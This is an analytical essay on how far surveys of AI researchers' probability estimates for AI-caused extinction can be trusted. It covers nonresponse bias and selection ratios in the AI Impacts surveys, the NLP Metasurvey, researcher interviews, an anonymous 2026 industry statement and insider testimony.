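In early October the team announced the survey to everyone on its list and invited questions. According to AI Impacts, the team then drew two random groups of 1,003 researchers and offered $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, with a charity donation as an alternative. Most people got their invitation on October 15 and up to four reminders before the survey closed on October 24. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

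Offering $50 helps reduce bias because it appeals to people whatever they think about extinction. It probably appeals less to well-paid people in industry, but this matters less if their opinions are similar to academics'.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could work out that extinction might come up. Grace doubts that many did, since the linked pages don't give the subject much prominence.

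A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but the analysis predicted a rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

### Leaving partway through

There was very little item nonresponse in 2023, which counts against some critics' suspicion that unconcerned people gave up when they reached the extinction questions. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one, which asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher.

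Grace works out a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the 5% who left early were the least worried people in the sample and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the question were the least worried of those left. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% probability. The 2022 survey was much weaker on this point because only 73% of its respondents finished.

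Grace also infers from the low dropout rate that dislike of the extinction questions did not keep many people from taking the survey. If it had, more of those who started should have quit on reaching those questions. This is some evidence, but people who have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey and expect $50 for it have good reasons to finish even if a question annoys them. Tim van Erven, for example, took part and regretted it only later.

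Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace thinks many had left before reaching that page, and most probably had ordinary reasons for leaving. But if all 492 would have given an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5% chance, counting them would lower the share who gave it 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%, just short of a majority.

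### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

The team compared public data on respondents and nonrespondents and found four groups that were less likely to respond. The table shows how much less likely they were, and how their opinions compared with other people's.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average | Opinions of those who responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in industry | 61% | Median of 5% for "extremely bad", the same as in universities |
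| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% put at least 5% on "extremely bad", against 57.8% of everyone |
| People who studied in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for Europe and for North America |

These percentages come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. The journal version instead describes the figures for women and industry as comparing each group's share of respondents with its share of nonrespondents. With a 15% response rate, the two measures differ by only about four percentage points.

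Correcting for these imbalances would hardly change the results. Women make up about one in ten of the people invited. If they were 20 percentage points less likely than men to put at least 5% on "extremely bad", weighting them correctly would lower the overall share who did so by less than one point. Giving more weight to people who studied in Asia would raise the estimates, because they gave higher probabilities. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner.

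Earlier surveys had similar results. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Zhang and colleagues found that 91% of their respondents and 89% of their nonrespondents were men, and saw no worrying sign of bias.

Comparing respondents and nonrespondents on these traits cannot rule out selection by opinion. Suppose that people who put at least a 5% chance on catastrophe were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, and that this held for men and women, in industry and universities, and on every continent. If opinions were also the same across these groups, respondents would match nonrespondents on every trait the team looked up, yet the survey would put the share of researchers with this view at 58% when it was really 41%. The traits hardly predict what people think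 about extinction, so balancing them can do little to correct this bias. In 2016 the team wrote that it could rule out large bias from the traits it had measured but not from others.

Weighting has the same limit. Pollsters often give extra weight to groups that respond too rarely, using a census or similar source to determine each group's proper share. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, it left their answers unweighted because no definitive source describes that population. AI Impacts has a list of the authors it invited and could weight its sample by gender or employer, but it could not weight by belief because no list records what those authors believe.

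### People who refuse because of the subject

Thomas Dietterich read the AI Impacts survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that he liked some of them, but that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as they had in previous years. He wanted a careful analysis of particular risks, and thought the survey mostly asked how much people should worry. A vague invitation can't prevent a refusal from someone who, like Dietterich, already knows what the survey asks.

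Refusals like this go back at least to one of the first surveys to ask about AI and existential catastrophe, which Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that he considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. When skeptics like Dreyfus don't answer, the sample looks more worried than the field.

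Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random and wrote to them personally, explaining that an answer would help measure bias. Only three replied. Two of them expected human-level machines sooner than their group's average. This doesn't support the idea that nonrespondents are skeptics, but three replies are too few to settle the matter.

AI Impacts gave people who declined to take the 2024 survey a link where they could say why. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands invited. Grace reports that two of the twelve wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI or long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace roughly estimates from this that 10% of nonrespondents had such motives, and thinks even that is too high.

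If 10% of the nonrespondents in 2023 had declined for these reasons and would all have answered below 5%, and the rest thought like the respondents, then the true share at 5% or more would be 53%. If the proportion who declined for these reasons were two in twelve, as in the informal poll, the share would be just under 50%. People who said they had no time are harder to classify because, as Grace acknowledges, some might have found the time if they had been more worried.

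A critic commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum is mainly concerned with this last group. The critic argues that many researchers aren't interested in AI risk, so they ignore surveys about it and would have answered this one differently. The critic also points out that several leading medical journals generally expect a response rate of at least 60% before they publish a survey, and cites a computer science professor who found the AI Impacts results out of line with what colleagues say. The professor's impression is weak evidence, since those colleagues are also a small and unrepresentative sample. The point about indifference is more serious, because there is no record of what indifferent researchers think. They don't write to journalists or explain themselves to the organizers.

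### Between 9% and 94%

Without assumptions about the people who did not answer, we can learn almost nothing from the survey about what most researchers believe. Of every 100 people AI Impacts reached, 15 answered, and about 9 of those gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the other 85 would have done the same, to about 94%, if all of them would have.

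A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. With 2,704 answers, the usual margin of error on 57.8% is about two percentage points, but that margin only covers chance variation in sampling people willing to answer. Inviting 200,000 researchers would shrink the margin and leave the range at 9% to 94%. The width of the range depends on the response rate, so it is not affected by whether 2,778 is a lot of people, which critics and defenders argue about.

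A higher response rate narrows the range, but slowly. At the 60% that medical journals ask for, the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 75% if the answers were divided in the same proportions. To prove that more than half of the researchers hold the view, without assuming anything about those who did not answer, the team would have needed answers from about 87% of them. Almost no survey of busy professionals reaches that level, so anyone who insists on certainty has to reject nearly all such surveys, including the UCL survey with its 4%.

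The extremes are also very unlikely. The true share of researchers who put at least 5% on catastrophe could be 9% only if all of them answered the survey and only 7% of everyone else did. Such a large difference in response rates is not a plausible result of a vague email and a $50 payment. It is more useful to ask how strongly opinion would have to affect participation before the conclusions changed.

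### How much selection it would take

A researcher counts as concerned here if they give at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The selection ratio is how many times more likely a concerned researcher is to respond than an unconcerned one. At a ratio of 1, opinion doesn't affect who responds, and the survey is accurate.

In a hypothetical survey with 100 respondents, 58 are concerned and 42 are not. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, each unconcerned respondent represents twice as many researchers as each concerned one, so the 42 should count as 84. The true share of concerned researchers would then be 58 out of 142, or 41%.

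The general formula follows in the same way. Let s be the share of respondents who are concerned, and r the selection ratio. The true share is

s / (s + r(1 − s))

The table applies this to the 2023 outcome question. The second column gives the response rates that each ratio implies for concerned and unconcerned people, given that 15% responded overall. The last column repeats the calculation with a stricter threshold of 10%, which 37.8% of respondents met.

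| Selection ratio | Response rates, concerned and unconcerned | True share at 5% or more | True share at 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% and 15% | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 18% and 12% | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 21% and 11% | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 28% and 9% | 31% | 17% |

The true share of concerned researchers falls below half, and the median below 5%, if concerned researchers are more than about 1.37 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones. At that ratio, 17% of concerned researchers and 13% of unconcerned ones respond. This small difference is enough to produce the nine-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents that would eliminate the majority.

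The minority who see a serious risk are much harder to explain by nonresponse bias alone. Even at a ratio of 3, nearly a third of the field would put at least a 5% chance on something like extinction, and one in six would put at least 10% on it. One in six of everyone AI Impacts reached is more than 3,000 researchers.

The median also falls less than the loss of the majority suggests. At a ratio of 2, the field's median would be the answer now at about the 36th percentile of respondents. That is probably 1% or 2%, close to what Zhang and colleagues found in 2019. The typical researcher would then put the chance of catastrophe below one in twenty, but researchers as a group would still not rule it out.

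Worried researchers could also have been less likely to respond, perhaps because they find the subject unpleasant or distrust surveys that might feed hype. If unconcerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as worried ones, the true share would be 67%. Nobody in the debate seems to think this likely, but no data rule it out.

### Whether a twofold effect is plausible

In the forum discussion, the critic's main opponent asked how large the critic thought the bias was. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance. The opponent estimated that the true figure would be about 20% if concerned people were three times as likely as others to answer, but thought a ratio of 3 implausibly large and would be surprised even by 2. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, so people's opinions about risk could affect their decision to answer only indirectly.

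The opponent added that a ratio of 2 would create what statisticians call a "piranha problem": a single outcome can't have many large, independent causes, much as a tank can't hold many piranhas. Many things affect whether someone answers an email, including how busy they are, how senior they are and whether they want $50. If an opinion the email never mentions could double the response rate, many other attitudes should have equally large effects, which isn't possible.

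This is a good argument against large effects from opinions unrelated to the survey. It is weaker for opinions about where AI is heading, because they affect how interesting a survey on the future of AI sounds. A researcher who thinks of AI as ordinary software may delete the email for that reason alone.

Müller and Bostrom's results show how large such effects can be when people know the subject. They surveyed four groups:

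| Group | People invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest probabilities of catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom reported an overall mean of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the mean to about 12%.

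That comparison overstates the problem for AI Impacts. The top two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, so they knew who was asking. The letter to the most-cited authors also named Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, whose subtitle includes "Dangers". AI Impacts sent a vague email to a single population of conference and journal authors, few of whom were enthusiasts for the subject.

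A higher response rate among enthusiasts could not by itself have created the 2023 majority. Suppose that the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines were all concerned, and were three times as likely to respond as anyone else. Correcting for this would lower the share who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more only from 58% to 55%. The median answer among people who had thought little about the subject was 5%, which also suggests that enthusiasts do not explain the result. Nonresponse could account for the majority only if concern made other researchers more likely to respond too.

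Grace offers some evidence that the organizers' reputation didn't affect whether people responded. The 2022 invitations carried different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. Before reminders, each combination had a response rate of 8% or 9%. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Even a careful one would have needed to compare the answers as well as the response rates, because a logo that attracted worried people and put off an equal number of skeptics would leave the response rate unchanged.

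The history of the surveys is more reassuring. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, and the median for "extremely bad" was already 5%. If its growing reputation had attracted worried researchers and driven others away, the median should have risen, unless the field as a whole became less worried. Response rates don't explain the lower median in 2019, since the rate was almost the same as in 2016.

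The forum opponent pointed out that the largest demographic differences in response, such as those between industry and academia, were about 1.5 to 1, and suggested that selection by opinion might be of a similar size. If so, the true share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more could be 30% or 50% rather than 40%. This is a sensible guess, but even this defender's estimate of the likely bias is large enough to turn the majority at 5% or more into a minority, which would take a ratio of only 1.37.

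A ratio between 1 and 2 seems most likely, given the vague invitation and the payment. That would put the share of researchers who see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome between about 41% and 58%. Grace's conclusion that many researchers take the possibility seriously holds across this range, but the stronger claim that most do is about as likely to be false as true.

### Designs that could measure the bias

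The best way to detect whether people's opinions affect whether they answer a survey is to randomly assign them to groups with different incentives to respond, then compare the groups' answers. Suppose AI Impacts offered $50 to a random half of its list and $500 to the other half. The two halves would hold the same opinions on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance would come from who responded, unless the payment itself changed what people wrote.

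For example, suppose 15% of the researchers offered $50 responded and 58% of those respondents were concerned, while 40% of those offered $500 responded and 50% were concerned. Among the extra 25% who responded because of the larger payment, only about 45% would be concerned. That would be direct evidence that reluctant people worry less, and it would suggest that those who turned down even $500 might worry less still. If the concerned share stayed at 58% as the response rate rose, the case that concern strongly affects who responds would be much weaker.

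AI Impacts has run a small version of this experiment, with its paid and unpaid groups of 1,003 people. Grace and colleagues used it to decide whether to pay everyone, and do not appear to have reported whether the two groups gave different answers. Each group probably gave no more than 100 or 200 answers before the team offered everyone payment, so a difference of less than about ten percentage points between them could easily be due to chance.

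Higher payments may not raise the response rate much. The forum critic suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. Even if 30% accepted, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 needed for 2,778 payments of $50. A survey team member replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The critic doubted this and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace still lists much larger payments to some respondents as a way to estimate the remaining bias.

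The alternative is to pursue a small random sample of nonrespondents with much more effort than anyone could spend on 15,000 people. The team might pick 400 of them, telephone them, approach them at conferences, and cut the survey to one or two questions. If 280 answered and 45% of those were concerned, the true share for the whole field would lie between about 35% and 61%, apart from sampling error. Without follow-up, the range is 9% to 94%, so 280 answers from the random sample would narrow it more than thousands of additional answers from volunteers.

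A personal email isn't enough, since Müller and Bostrom got only three replies from 28 people. Meeting people face to face seems to work better. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 and collected email addresses from 406 who agreed to take part. About 40% of them completed the survey. The true response rate is lower, because that figure excludes people who refused on the spot. A team that also counted refusals would know how many people it was missing.

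Comparing early and late respondents could help test whether nonrespondents think differently, without a new survey. AI Impacts sent four reminders in 2023, and people who answered only after the last one were presumably closer to not answering than those who replied on the first day. If the late respondents gave lower probabilities of catastrophe than the early ones, the nonrespondents would probably give lower ones still. Grace and colleagues do not appear to have published this comparison, though their survey software should have recorded when each person replied.

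## Whether researchers say in private what they do not say in public

A researcher is holding back a belief if they would otherwise be willing to state it but keep quiet because speaking up might harm them. One who puts the chance of extinction at 10% in an anonymous survey, and has never mentioned extinction in public, isn't necessarily holding back.

The AI Impacts surveys can't show which researchers keep their concerns private, because they recorded only anonymous answers. A direct test would be to tell a random half of the respondents that their names will appear beside their answers. Suppose that 40% of the anonymous half gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but only 25% of the named half did. If equal numbers in each half finished the survey, the 15-point gap would measure concern that people express only in private. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on machine learning researchers,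 so the available evidence is less direct.

### What language researchers thought in 2022

Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. The published results cover only the 327 of its 480 respondents who had published enough in the field to qualify.

Among respondents who took a side on each statement, 36% found an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible this century, and 58% agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for people in their field. For every statement in the survey, less than 20% of respondents took neither side, so at least 29% of all respondents must have agreed with the statement about catastrophe.

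The 58% is a poor measure of worry, since a researcher could want to study AGI for its benefits. The 36% is more relevant, but "plausible" could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% are seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI. That is reasonable for negative effects in general, but people who agree only with a milder statement have not said that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible.

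Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm existing systems do to these groups may make them more pessimistic. Many of those who agreed also expected language research to have a good effect on the world overall. Among people with that expectation, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those without it.

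### Guessing what colleagues think

The "meta" in the survey's name refers to a second set of questions. After each group of statements, respondents predicted what share of the target population would agree with each one, choosing from five equal ranges that ran from 0–20% to 80–100%. To calculate the average prediction, the team used the midpoint of each range, so 20–40% counted as 30%.

The table compares the average prediction with the share who agreed. The first four rows are the survey's whole section on AGI and major risks, and the last three come from other sections.

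| Statement, shortened | Average prediction | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |
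| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important language problem | 47% | 17% |
| Most research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| The field should draw more on neighboring sciences | 53% | 82% |

On average, respondents' estimates of their field's views were off by two points on the importance of AGI and one point on catastrophe. They were off by 30 points on whether scaling up would be enough, the largest error in the survey. The method can therefore detect when researchers misjudge their field's views, and it found almost no such error on catastrophe.

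### Pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view, wrongly believe that most of the others hold the opposite view, and act on that belief. In the standard example, nobody understands a lecture, but each student sees no raised hands, concludes that everyone else is following, and stays silent too.

If this were happening with AI risk, most researchers would be worried but would keep quiet because each thought almost no one else was. Michael and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a junior researcher avoids a topic they think is important because they believe the community doesn't value it. The Metasurvey would show this pattern if a high share of respondents agreed with a statement but respondents predicted that the share would be low.

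On catastrophe, 64% of people who took a side disagreed with the statement, so the results don't fit the idea of a worried majority that people don't know about. They don't fit a weaker version either, in which a worried minority is larger than people think, because the average prediction of its size was slightly too high.

The statement about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution comes closer to being a hidden majority view. Respondents underestimated agreement with it by 16 points, but they still predicted, on average, that a majority would agree. The clearest case in the table is unrelated to AI risk. About two thirds of respondents thought most research in their field was of dubious value, while the average prediction was just under half. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to voice this view in public.

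An average prediction can be close to the true figure even when many individual predictions are far off. Across the whole survey, respondents' predictions missed by about 19 to 21 percentage points on average, and the few respondents who were completely confident did worst. On whether governments should regulate language technology, the average prediction was that 35% would agree, and 41% did, but 31% of respondents had predicted that fewer than a fifth would. Some researchers who worried about catastrophe may likewise have thought they were nearly alone and kept quiet for that reason, while others may have overestimated how many colleagues shared the worry. Michael and colleagues do not appear to report the predictions of worried respondents separately.

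Some of the accuracy may also be luck. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and the average predictions for all 32 statements fell between 35% and 73%, while the shares who agreed ranged from 17% to 89%. The true share for the statement about catastrophe, 36%, was near the bottom of the range of predictions, so guessing near the middle added little error. Respondents did know that the statement was unpopular, since only three of the 32 had a lower average prediction.

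The comparison also mixes two groups, because respondents made predictions about everyone in the target population, while the 36% describes only the 5% who took the survey. If the rest were less worried, the true share is below 36%, and researchers were overestimating their colleagues' concern.

Finally, respondents predicted how colleagues would answer an anonymous survey, not what colleagues say aloud. Researchers could know that a third of their field finds catastrophe plausible and still consider the subject unfit for a seminar. The Metasurvey is good evidence that language researchers in 2022 did not greatly misjudge one another on this question, but it did not measure whether they spoke freely.

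### Anonymous interviews in 2025

The best evidence on whether researchers feel free to talk comes from interviews. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, who also ran the survey of familiarity with AI safety, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems doing AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that 20 of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make other risks worse by speeding up everything else.

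The team invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own abilities. Eight came from related conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. Participants were anonymous by default, could skip questions, and could review their quotes before publication. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, which the study defines as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

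Most of the participants had already worked on the topic or knew someone who thought they had views on it, so they are not typical quiet researchers. The figure of 20 out of 25 is also not a count of people who expect extinction. Participants most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Field alone coded the interviews by theme, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the published charts, so another reader might have reached a slightly different number.

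The interviews are more useful for what participants reported about their workplaces. All those at frontier companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth and often had thought little about it. But 20 of the 25 participants named automated research as a top risk, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so.

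Two participants described pressure to keep quiet in universities. One, a doctoral student, said that academics who raise such scenarios risk ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". The other, who worked at a frontier company rather than a university, said that people in academic settings feel they can't discuss the subject without losing funding. A professor said that skepticism is part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

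Another doctoral student gave a simpler explanation, that most AI researchers don't think about the problem at all. Both explanations could be true of different people. The interviews show that some researchers believe raising the subject can hurt their standing with colleagues, but a few remarks aren't enough to tell how many stay silent for that reason.

### A statement that people could sign anonymously

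In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of AI development that anyone eligible could sign without making their name public. It warns of "a real risk" that AI could advance too fast for people to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that two nonprofits organized the statement and that it doesn't ask anyone to stop anything now.

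*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list saved on July 28, the day the statement came out. Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267, nearly a quarter, did not. The list grew to more than 1,200 signatories, according to Fortune (2026), and to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August.

| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Share of the list |
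| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The 267 anonymous signers are the most direct evidence here that some people agree with a warning about AI but don't want to say so under their own names. For every 100 people who signed publicly, another 31 signed anonymously.

It is less clear whether they were afraid, and of what. Many of them were probably not worried about opposing their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed by name, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies after it appeared. Some may have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse.

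The barriers were more explicit in 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The share of anonymous signatures was much lower in 2026, which would fit with speaking up having become less risky. But the two documents are very different, since the 2024 letter criticized the companies and the 2026 statement had their leaders' support.

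Several signatories hoped the list would show colleagues how many others agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people at the companies and in both China and the United States see that the others also want to slow down. Both assume that agreement was wider than it looked, which is close to saying there was pluralistic ignorance. Their comments are evidence of what they believed about their colleagues, but nobody appears to have measured whether they were right.

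A signature is also weak evidence of how high the signer thinks the risk is. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that good outcomes are the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophic ones is high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed despite thinking the current pace is not yet dangerous. The named signatories also include people who are not researchers, such as recruiters, sales staff and a lawyer.

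### Jacob Coxon's testimony

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and made the most explicit claim yet that people in AI say different things in private than in public. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his statement in full.

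This is one person's testimony. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he could have heard such conversations. He didn't name the people or report what they had said, so nobody can compare their private statements with their public ones. Fortune (2026) criticized him for offering no specifics, and cited the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". Those critics mainly wanted evidence that the companies had been negligent, but his claim about private fear also lacks specifics.

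Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem more powerful. If so, staff would be calmer in private than in public. Coxon had less reason than most to take part in such marketing, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity in Anthropic vested.

Other employees soon supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, people with more years in the field were slightly less likely to give catastrophe a 5% chance. Both can be true, because a senior employee of a young company may have been in the field for less than ten years.

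Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies like these and described the people who wrote them as seeming to have "been holding it in". That is doubtful for several of them, since Hubinger, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Drake Thomas of Anthropic had all signed the July statement by name, as had Marks and Coxon himself. The replies confirm Coxon's claim that some company staff think AI could kill everyone, but they are weaker evidence for his claim that executives tone this down for the press.

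Anna Wang of Anthropic came closer to describing quiet colleagues when she said Coxon's view was common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work. Axios also reported that dozens of people inside the leading companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. The reporting is useful support from outside the companies, but reporters don't choose their sources at random, and Axios called the warnings impossible to validate.

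Wolfe wrote in his reply that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but he called the pace of progress terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid a bad outcome. He is sincerely worried without having a settled number, so a survey that asked him for a percentage might get an improvised answer.

### From company staff to the wider field

Employees of a few companies are a small and unusual part of the field. Some participants told Field and colleagues that strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies, so what staff say to one another privately is a poor guide to what a professor of computer vision thinks. Where company leaders talk openly about an intelligence explosion, researchers who find the idea silly may be the ones who keep quiet. None of this evidence measures how much doubt goes unspoken inside the companies.

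The 867 people who signed the public statement by name are no longer silent, at least about whether AI could escape human control, so they fall outside the group whose beliefs are in question. The 267 who signed anonymously still look silent to outsiders, but they cared enough to sign, and many silent researchers may not care that much.

The most suggestive comparison for academics is in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% both in universities and in industry. If academics avoid the subject because they fear ridicule, we would expect similar private answers but less public discussion. However, "industry" in that survey covers far more than the frontier companies, and an academic who had never considered the question might also have answered 5%. A survey could help distinguish fear of ridicule from lack of thought by including a question about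 whether academics have ever avoided mentioning catastrophic risk because of what colleagues or funders might think. No published survey of the field seems to have included one.

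## Whether their priorities fit the probabilities they state

A researcher who believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction should be concerned about it and want more done to prevent it, even if they never mention it at work. They might also want AI to advance more slowly. AI Impacts asked researchers about their priorities as well as their probabilities, so we can compare the two for signs that they meant the numbers they wrote.

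### Support for safety research

In each survey, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. It defined safety research as research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do.

| Year | People answering | Wanted "more" or "much more" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
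| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

These figures come from Grace and colleagues' journal paper; Grace first reported 69% for 2022. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance, but the two-point rise since then could easily be. Opinion probably moved further than the table suggests, because respondents were asked how much safety research they wanted relative to the current amount. There was more safety research in 2022 than in 2016, so a researcher whose ideal amount had stayed the same would have been less likely to ask for more.

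The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% over the same period, so a change in the typical estimate of catastrophe can't explain why another fifth of respondents came to want more safety research. They may have been thinking of faults in systems already in use, which the definition also covers.

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, and 70% wanted more safety research. Those figures imply that at least 28% did both. We would expect people who believe their estimate of 5% or more to support safety research, but at least 12% of respondents supported it while putting the chance below 5%.

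### Concern about eleven scenarios

In 2023 AI Impacts also showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked whether each deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Respondents could rate every scenario as extreme, whereas the UCL team had asked for a single top worry.

The table lists the scenarios in order of how many "extreme" ratings they received, starting with the most. Grace and colleagues give exact combined shares for the five scenarios with the most "substantial" or "extreme" ratings. The combined shares for the other six must lie between 30% and 71%.

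| Scenario, shortened | Substantial or extreme concern |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Biased AI systems make injustice worse | 30–71% |
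| A powerful AI system has its goals not set right and causes a catastrophe | 30–71% |
| People spend less time with one another and more with AI | 30–71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 30–71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | 30–71% |
| Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | 30–71% |

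The two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth. This seems odd given the answers to the extinction questions, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of AI with fatal or similarly permanent results. Someone who believed this would presumably rank a catastrophe from badly set goals above biased hiring software.

Even the lowest-ranked scenarios, though, worried more than 30% of respondents. Misinformation was also already happening in 2023, and people expected it to continue. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. A respondent could reasonably give the same rating to a 10% chance of disaster and a near-certainty of fake news.

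The ratings of the engineered-virus scenario are harder to reconcile with the stated probabilities. More people gave that scenario an extreme rating than gave one to the catastrophe from badly set goals. Yet on the extinction questions, people gave higher probabilities when the wording named loss of control than when it covered every way AI could cause extinction, including viruses. Respondents may have been picturing smaller attacks when they rated the virus scenario, such as one that kills thousands. If they weren't, their concerns don't match their probabilities.

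### How fast AI should advance

AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They answered as follows:

| Preferred rate | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

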